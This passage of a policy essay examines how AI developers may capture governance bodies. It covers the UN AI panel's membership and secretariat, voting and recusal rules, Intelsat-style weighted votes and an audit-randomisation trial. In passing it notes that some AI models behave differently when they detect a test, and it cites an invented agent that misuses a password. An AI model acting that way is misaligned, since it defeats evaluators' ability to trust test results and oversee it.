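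In this case the developer's evidence made the danger look larger. A company can benefit from that, because customers will want a model for defence if it would be dangerous in the hands of criminals. Relying on developers' data can therefore lead assessors to overstate a risk as well as to miss one, and they would need to know which claims outsiders had reproduced.

### Which members' subjects became priorities

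The last complaint bears most directly on membership. Tucker and colleagues say the report emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk, gives much less attention to the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause, and so mirrors the research of some of the panel's most prominent members. They object that the panel has not explained how it chose and ranked its subjects, though they do not doubt these members' integrity.

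The alleged tilt is towards catastrophic risk. If developers' employees had played down the dangers of their products, we would expect the opposite. Industry influence is still possible, because talk of future catastrophe can also draw attention away from harms that companies are causing now. But expertise is a simpler explanation, since Bengio has worked on the extreme risks of AI for several years and leads LawZero, an organisation he co-founded to develop safer systems.

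The space the report gives to each topic offers only limited support for the complaint. In the executive summary, the paragraph on present harms, such as sexual deepfakes and deaths linked to chatbots, has about 130 words. The paragraph on possible catastrophes has about 145, and the one on inequality and concentrated power has about 40. In the body, the sections on shared reality, human rights, democracy, culture and children take up about nine pages. The sections on AI agents and security take up about four, or between five and six with the section on testing, which also discusses deception.

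The wording supports the critics more. The report calls AI agents a step change that "demands action" and warns against building systems with "a potential for catastrophic harm". Its passages on discrimination state that the harm exists but are shorter and less urgent.

The critics may have understated their point, because other members' research also appears in the report. Ressa is known for her work on disinformation, and the report has a section on the erosion of "shared reality". Sonia Livingstone studies children's rights online, which take up a large part of another section. The report repeatedly cites a paper co-written by panel member Anna Korhonen to argue that AI neglects most languages. A full-page box on why fluent text can be false is adapted from an article by Schölkopf and a colleague.

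This is some of the best evidence from an AI body that membership and content correlate, but it does not show that the members' interests determined the subjects. The UN wanted an assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and effects across many fields, and it picked experts in those fields. That aim could explain both the choice of members and the choice of subjects. A panel without Livingstone might still have covered children's rights, which were already prominent at the UN, though perhaps in less detail. It is harder to say how a panel without Bengio would have described loss of control.

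Virginia Dignum, one of the critics, reportedly threatened, along with Floridi, to leave the EU's ethics group over long-term risks. She also served on the advisory body that recommended creating the UN panel, as the commentary discloses. Her earlier stance on long-term risks suggests that she would have argued for a different order of priorities if she had been on the panel, though it doesn't make the criticism wrong.

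### Where the secretariat sits

The sources disagree about who runs the UN panel's secretariat. Tucker and colleagues place it within the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), which has its own policy mandate. Oweke says that governments were unwilling to give the job to ODET and wanted to use the expertise of many UN bodies, through an inter-agency working group on AI. The resolution asks the Secretary-General to draw on the whole UN system, including that group, and names no single office.

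According to the United Nations report, ODET coordinates the secretariat through its head, and ODET staff handle fundraising and logistics. Three people from United Nations University help with editing and drafting, and nine rapporteurs come from other UN bodies, including UNESCO, ITU and the human rights office. The report therefore supports Oweke on what governments wanted and, for the most part, Tucker and colleagues on who is in charge.

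The drafting staff answer to the panel on the report's content and to their university on administrative matters. This gives the panel some protection, but ODET coordinates the panel's work and helps raise money for it. ODET was also one of the three UN bodies that reviewed candidates for the panel, as Guterres said when the Assembly appointed its members.

Some passages in the report suit the UN. The panel starts from the premise that the UN is the foremost global forum for risks of this scale. It calls a UN-based platform a "promising option" for permanent talks between developers, governments and scientists, and says that a global AI fund proposed by the Secretary-General may help poorer countries. Many members may sincerely hold these views, some of which appear in earlier UN agreements. But it is fair to ask who drafted these passages, as readers would if a company had hosted the panel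 and the report had recommended the company's services.

### Proposed changes and the next report

Tucker and colleagues make five recommendations, three to the panel and two to governments and the UN. They ask the panel to publish its method for weighing evidence, ranking subjects and reaching decisions; to release summaries of its meetings and its responses to outside comments; and to set out competing views with a stated level of confidence. They ask governments and the UN to publish every member's interests and the details of all funding, and to set up a standing committee on conflicts of interest with rules on recusal. They also recommend pooling donations, so that no government's money pays for a particular output, and separating the panel's scientific work from its secretariat.

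Tucker and colleagues point to three existing models for handling members' interests. The European Medicines Agency publishes individual declarations in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and in reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues prefer the first.

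The United Kingdom had already asked for a published method in February. The July report says that members held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, but it does not explain how they settled disputes or who drafted which section. Oweke notes that governments left the panel to write its own rules, whereas member states set the climate panel's rules. It is unclear whether the UN panel has since answered its critics or adopted a policy on conflicts of interest.

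The panel's next annual report will inform a UN meeting on AI governance in New York in May 2027, according to Mila. The members' terms run until February 2029, so most of the same people will probably write it. If the panel adopts new rules on disclosure or disagreement before then, comparing that report with the previous one could show whether the rules change what largely the same members say about risk, although new evidence about AI may also explain some of the differences.

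The panel could test this more directly by asking each member to estimate the main risks privately before drafting starts. Suppose the seven company employees put the chance of a serious loss-of-control accident within ten years at 2%, and the other 33 members put it at 5%. The panel could publish both figures with the final text. Readers would then know how far the two groups differed at the start and which group's estimate was closer to the report's.

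## Rules meant to limit capture and whether they work

### Hearing developers without giving them a vote

In April 2025, four months before the General Assembly created the UN panel, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) recommended a design that would draw on developers' knowledge but keep their employees out of the final decisions. Four working groups of 15 to 20 specialists would report twice a year on subjects such as AI's capabilities and risks. A committee of 15 to 20 experts would combine their reports into an annual one, and a council of 40 states would approve it.

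The expert committee would exclude anyone who works for a company or a government, or who earns significant consulting fees from one. Developers would instead sit on an industry advisory council, which would meet at least three times a year and comment on drafts. The council could add a footnote to the report if all its members agreed. Each working group could include up to three people with ties to industry or civil society.

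Company employees would therefore have no vote on the annual report, but they could still affect its contents. The working groups would decide by consensus, so even three employees in a group of 18 could hold up a text with a sustained objection. Morse and colleagues partly deal with this by asking each group to include every credible position, so that nobody has to win the argument to get a view into the report. Someone must still decide which positions are credible, though, and a reassuring view that few experts hold could look as well supported as the majority's. The ban also doesn't cover former employees, who may still think as their old colleagues do.

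The 40 states could change the experts' wording only by a two-thirds vote, or 27 states, so any 14 could protect a sentence the experts had written. A state that lost the vote could record its dissent in a footnote. But the council would also need a two-thirds vote to approve the whole report. If a report that fell short went unpublished, 14 states could threaten to block it unless the experts softened a passage beforehand. That would give those states more influence over the text than the amendment rule suggests.

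The UN adopted neither the ban on company employees nor approval by states, so this design remains untested. At the medicines body ICH, the nearest precedent, testing requirements continued to loosen after companies lost their vote, which suggests that removing their vote may change little while the same people draft the text. Excluding those people altogether can mean losing expertise, as happened at the FDA. The Oxford researchers try to avoid that loss by consulting developers regularly, hoping developers will then share more of what they know. In the biased-informant model, however, regular meetings would make developers' claims more credible only if the experts could also check them.

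### Disclosure and recusal

When members disclose their ties, colleagues and readers can take those ties into account. Recusal removes the member from the decision. Both work best when the interest is specific. If the EU panel is considering an alert about one company's model, a member with a grant from that company can withdraw and leave 59 others to decide. On a risk management standard that binds every developer, a strict recusal rule would remove all the developers' employees.

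Recusal can also make a decision harder to pass. An alert from the EU panel needs the support of 31 of its 60 members. If that number stays the same when six members withdraw, supporters need 31 of the remaining 54, or 57% instead of 52%. Each recusal then has the same effect as a vote against the alert, and a developer could benefit from ties to its likely critics. The panel could avoid this by requiring a majority of only the members entitled to vote on the matter.

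The FDA's experience suggests that disclosure does not remove bias, because some studies found that advisers with ties voted differently even when everyone in the room had heard about them. But researchers could measure the difference only because the ties were disclosed. Disclosure is also less disruptive than the other rules, since a committee can publish its members' employers without losing any members.

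The European Commission requires the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have secured balanced representation in their AI work, but it has no list of experts' employers against which to check those reports. As a compromise between full disclosure and none, an outside reviewer could inspect members' interests confidentially and publish only the totals, much as the European Ombudsman examined documents from the standards organisations during her inquiry. Readers would then know how many members had interests to declare, but not whether the person who drafted a particular clause was one of them.

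### Caps and double majorities

A bloc of members can pass a text alone if its share of the votes meets the quota, and can block one if the other members cannot reach the quota without it. With a two-thirds quota, any bloc with more than a third of the votes can block a text, so a 40% cap on each member's votes would still leave a member at the cap with a veto.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes the voting rules of Intelsat, an organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. The United States had 60.1% of the votes, but for 14 kinds of important decision it needed another 12.5% from other members, which it could not get without some European support. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after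 60 days so that the Europeans could not block them indefinitely. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the United States could then win with their support alone.

Most of Intelsat's decisions were unanimous. The rules may have made the United States negotiate until everyone agreed, or the members may have agreed anyway. The members were choosing satellites and contracts, so their record shows that such rules can work in practice but provides little evidence of how the rules affect judgements of risk.

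Under a double majority, such as CEN's voting rule, a proposal must pass two counts. MacAskill applies the idea to AI in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), where AGI means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The United States would have 52% of the votes, and the eight other founding members on the suggested list (the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would together have 15%. Most decisions would need a simple majority, while major ones would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine.

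The table shows who could pass a major decision if the eight shared their 15% equally and other countries held the remaining 33%.

| In favour | Share of votes | Founding members | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | 1 of 9 | Fails both tests |
| United States and five other founders | 61.4% | 6 of 9 | Fails on votes |
| United States and all eight other founders | 67% | 9 of 9 | Passes |
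| United States, four other founders and all other countries | 92.5% | 5 of 9 | Fails on founding members |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | 8 of 9 | Fails on votes |

The United States could block a major decision but not pass one alone. Any four of the other founders, with 7.5% of the votes between them, could also block one. The second count protects small founders from being outvoted by giving them a joint veto, which makes deadlock more likely.

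Whether deadlock is dangerous depends on what happens without a decision. In MacAskill's plan, major decisions include deploying a system and releasing its weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. A deadlock would keep the system unreleased. If the same voting rule applied to new safety limits, a deadlock would block them. A body that wants to guard against underrating risks should therefore require large majorities to release a system, but not to restrict one.

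Companies could buy some of the shares in the project, but only countries could vote. If companies bought the 23% on offer to later investors and those shares were not counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%. It would then meet the two-thirds requirement alone, and the only remaining check on it would be the required number of founding members.

### Paid places for civil society and small states

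Grants cover time and travel for organisations that could not otherwise take part, so developers' employees are less often the only people in the room who have read the draft. According to the European Commission, EU funding for the four organisations that represent civil society in standards work grew between 2015 and 2023. Their work in technical committees also grew. The grants probably helped, but new laws that rely on standards also gave these organisations more reason to attend.

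Funding does not guarantee that an organisation will work actively on AI standards. The environmental group ECOS receives more than twice as much as the trade union confederation ETUC, but seems only to monitor the AI standards, perhaps because it has other priorities. The Commission's evaluation also found obstacles that paying for travel cannot remove, including the length of the process, how standards organisations govern themselves and a shortage of people who know how standards work. Public bodies can provide some of the missing knowledge. For example, the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) has signed an agreement to contribute its research and expertise to JTC 21.

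The posts people hold probably matter as much as the number of people taking part. In West Bengal, reserving ordinary council seats for women disappointed observers, but reserving the post of council chief for women changed what councils built. A grant that pays one person to lead a working group or write a first draft may therefore achieve more than one that pays several people to attend.

The case for paying for small states' delegates to attend is strongest where votes are close. Funding a few more delegations could have changed the result of the Codex vote on ractopamine. But a government or company that pays for delegates can choose those it expects to agree with it, and some patient representatives at the FDA came from groups that received money from drug companies. A public fund with fixed criteria would reduce this problem.

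None of this shows that funded members change a standard's treatment of risk. The EU could test this by choosing at random among equally qualified applicants when it can't fund them all, then comparing how far the concerns of funded and unfunded groups appear in the final text. Groups on the same committee might affect each other's success, so it would be better to fund extra members only on randomly chosen committees and compare those with the rest.

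### Separating the estimate from the decision

If the same people estimate a danger and set the limit, they can adjust the estimate to justify the limit they want. Many bodies therefore have experts make the estimate and governments set the limit. At Codex, the states' vote on ractopamine could not change the experts' estimate of its safety, which is modest evidence that separating the two tasks works.

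Governments can also influence an estimate by choosing the experts. Morse and colleagues point to the International Civil Aviation Organization, where a council of 36 states appoints the expert commission that oversees the technical working groups. The AI council they propose would approve the list of experts before receiving the experts' report, so a state that could not change the report's wording might still have helped choose who wrote it.

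The plan also lets states amend the experts' findings. For example, 27 states could together change the description of a risk from "likely" to "possible". However, each working group would publish its report as a preliminary draft as soon as the group had approved it. Readers could compare these drafts with the annual report to see where the meaning had changed, though they would still have to work out whether the experts or the states had changed it. Early publication would make interference easier to detect and more embarrassing, but would not prevent it.

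The experts' work cannot be completely separated from the governing board's, because experts make value judgements too. For example, the invented AI agent misused a password once in 25,000 ordinary sessions and once in 500 deliberate tests. An expert who must give one figure has to decide which evidence to trust, and her answer may depend on how bad she thinks it would be to miss a danger. She could instead report both figures and explain when each applies, leaving the board to decide whether to set its limit for ordinary use or for attacks. This would make the report longer and harder to summarise.

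### Random assignment and central payment of auditors

The best evidence for any of these rules comes from industrial plants in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit yearly audits to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied plants that chose and paid their own private auditors.

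The system already had safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for false reports. Even so, auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), less than the cost of taking and testing the samples. Some auditors were evidently inventing at least part of their results.

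The trial covered 473 plants and lasted two years. Chance decided which plants, about half of them, entered a new system.

| | Ordinary audits | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, by lot |
| Who paid | The plant, 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Checks on accuracy | Measurements for research only, without warning to auditors | Independent engineers repeated 20% of readings, unannounced |
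| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, fees from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 6% |

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. If readings followed a bell curve, that would move a plant from the middle of the range to about 42nd out of 100, counting from the cleanest. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

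Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest firms. This result also bears on an argument by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to be impartial. The auditors in Gujarat changed their reports when their incentives changed, whatever they felt about their clients.

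The trial cannot show which part of the new system mattered most, because every plant under that system got all the parts at once. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on each other. Without checks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. Auditors known for leniency would still win business if there were checks but no random assignment. A scientific panel that pooled its donations but changed nothing else should therefore not expect similar results.

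In a similar scheme for AI, developers could pay into a fund, a public body could assign evaluators to their models at random, and a second team could repeat some of the tests without warning. If each result had a 20% chance of being retested, an evaluator who falsified ten results would have only an 11% chance of having none of them retested.

The effect may well be smaller in AI, however. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and more than 30 audit firms, while few companies build the most advanced AI. An evaluator assigned by lot might still hope for a job or contract from the developer. Also, two laboratories that measure the same waste water correctly should get similar results, whereas two AI evaluators can agree because they use the same poor test.

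Gujarat's plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls for the visit, much as some AI models behave differently when they detect a test. But the plants also had to fear a regulator that could cut off their electricity. Honest evaluations might not make AI systems safer if nobody could penalise a developer for a bad result.

### Rules written by public authorities

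Karen Yeung, a law professor, and Patricia Shaw, who runs a consultancy, want to take some subjects away from standards committees. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* sets out their "twin track" proposal. Committees would keep standards that mainly make products work together or provide minimum levels of health and safety. The European Commission would oversee the writing of "common specifications" where a company's interests conflict directly with those of the people its product affects, or where protecting those people is politically controversial.

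The committees would clearly handle a file format for an AI system's logs, while a rule on how often a hiring system may reject qualified applicants from one ethnic group would go to the Commission. But a risk management standard covers both kinds of subject, and companies could lobby over which body should handle it. Yeung and Shaw acknowledge that the criteria need more work.

Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) suggests common specifications for safety and fundamental rights concerns that the standards miss, and a benchmarking institute for questions that JTC 21 avoids or answers poorly. BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) asks the EU to list subjects on which standards may not support legislation, such as the definition of fundamental rights. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, argue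 that technical standards cannot certify compliance with fundamental rights. If they are right, giving civil society more seats on JTC 21 would not solve the problem, because the committee's standards still could not establish whether an AI system complies with those rights.

Public authorship could also make the process less open. Kommerskollegium's *Common Specifications*, a brief from Sweden's trade agency, notes that the EU consults stakeholders and member states before it requests a harmonised standard, but that it is unclear who would take part in drafting common specifications. Common specifications might also conflict with ISO and IEC's copyright and with World Trade Organization rules, which require countries to use international standards as a basis. *Joint statement Common Specifications*, published by Spain's standards body, adds that the existing organisations have the necessary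 expertise and that nobody has properly studied the cost of replacing it. Standards bodies have an interest in keeping this work, but the question of cost is fair. The Commission would have to hire experts or ask companies for help, and asking companies would bring back much of the influence the rule was meant to block.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the closest test so far of whether rules meant to limit capture work. The Commission ran the process and independent experts wrote the text, yet developers still had privileged access to the drafters.

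In February 2026 the European Commission was not planning common specifications for the AI Act, but said it would reconsider if JTC 21's finished standards proved inadequate. It prefers to review the committee's work. A year earlier, about a dozen officials had read all the draft standards and found problems with their scope, structure and level of detail. Member states and the European Parliament can object to a standard after the EU cites it, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the standard's legal effect.

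Reviewing rules takes less work than writing them, and the Commission has already used review to reject ISO/IEC 42001's concept of risk as a basis for the AI Act. But when a finished draft is late and companies are waiting for it, officials must choose between leaving companies without a standard and accepting a limit that may be weak. A credible plan to write common specifications would strengthen the Commission's position even if it never had to use them.

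### More votes for leading states

Some proposals give the states that lead in AI more power, on the grounds that they would otherwise not join. How much more varies widely between proposals.

| Design | Votes of the leading state | What it could do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, 1964 | 60.1%, with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5% | Pass routine decisions and block any decision |
| Intelsat, from 1973 | At most 40% | Not pass a decision |
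| MacAskill's AGI project | 52% | Pass most decisions and block any decision |
| Morse and colleagues' council | One vote in 40 | Add a dissenting footnote |

MacAskill and Hadshar argue that any feasible international AGI project must be attractive to the United States, because the country could otherwise go ahead alone. The United States could also have built a satellite network alone, but it chose to work with partners, partly to win influence in developing countries and to prevent the telephone company AT&T from gaining a monopoly. It avoided negotiating through the UN, where it expected pressure for one vote per country, and insisted on weighted votes. Its allies accepted because a minority share gave them access to the technology and some say over it, and they could not build a rival system.

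This history supports the claim that a leading state will join if it gets a majority of the votes, but it does not show that the state would refuse anything less. After 1973 the United States remained a member with at most 40% of the votes, and an American company gradually lost its role as manager of the system. Forethought explains that the Americans had expected this and traded later influence for control over early decisions, such as which type of satellite to use.

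The same trade would be riskier with AI. The early decisions might include how to test a system and when to release it, and reducing a member's votes later could not undo a serious accident. Forethought's plan provides for a new agreement within five years of AGI's arrival, or in 2045 if that comes sooner, so the United States could keep its majority throughout the years when the body makes its most important judgements of risk.

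Weighted votes also give the leading member a reason to argue for a measure that increases its own share. Intelsat based its votes on estimated telephone traffic and included domestic calls of more than 2,000 kilometres. Calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico therefore increased the American share. An AI body that weighted votes by computing power or investment would face similar arguments.

MacAskill's plan uses technical controls as well as votes to restrain the United States. It would give every founding member access to switches that can shut down the project's data centres, and would divide the encrypted model weights among the founders so that using them required two-thirds to agree. In a serious dispute, these controls could matter more than the voting rule, provided they worked and the host country did not disable them. MacAskill admits that his founding group is unrepresentative and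 unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only feasible alternative to control by one country.

Other countries may have more bargaining power than they did in 1964. The United States depends on the Dutch company ASML for the machines that make advanced chips, and on TSMC in Taiwan for the chips themselves. Countries that supply essential equipment could demand a larger share of the votes, but the longer negotiations would delay the project.

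The Oxford proposal borrows from the IAEA instead. It recommends an informal norm that leading AI countries have seats on the 40-state council, because their absence would damage the panel's credibility. Even if six such countries always voted together, they would need eight more to block an amendment. The General Assembly would elect the council every three years, so the leading countries would not choose their own successors, whereas on the IAEA's board they in effect can. They could still become hard to remove if other states came to treat their seats as permanent.

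A panel that only assesses risk can manage without the leading state as a member more easily than a joint project can, because it needs information from that state's companies but not the state's vote. American developers reviewed the International AI Safety Report even though the United States had not nominated anyone to its advisory panel. Offering the United States extra votes on the UN panel would probably not have won its support, since it objected to the panel's existence.

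Participation seems to depend largely on what a company or state would lose by leaving. Drug companies stayed in ICH after losing their vote because they still needed common rules for selling medicines in several markets. AI developers have a similar reason to help write European standards, because the standards will make it easier to sell their systems in the EU. A body that offers this benefit can keep developers involved without giving them a vote on what counts as an acceptable risk. A scientific panel has less to offer and may have to rely on laws that require companies to hand over their test results.
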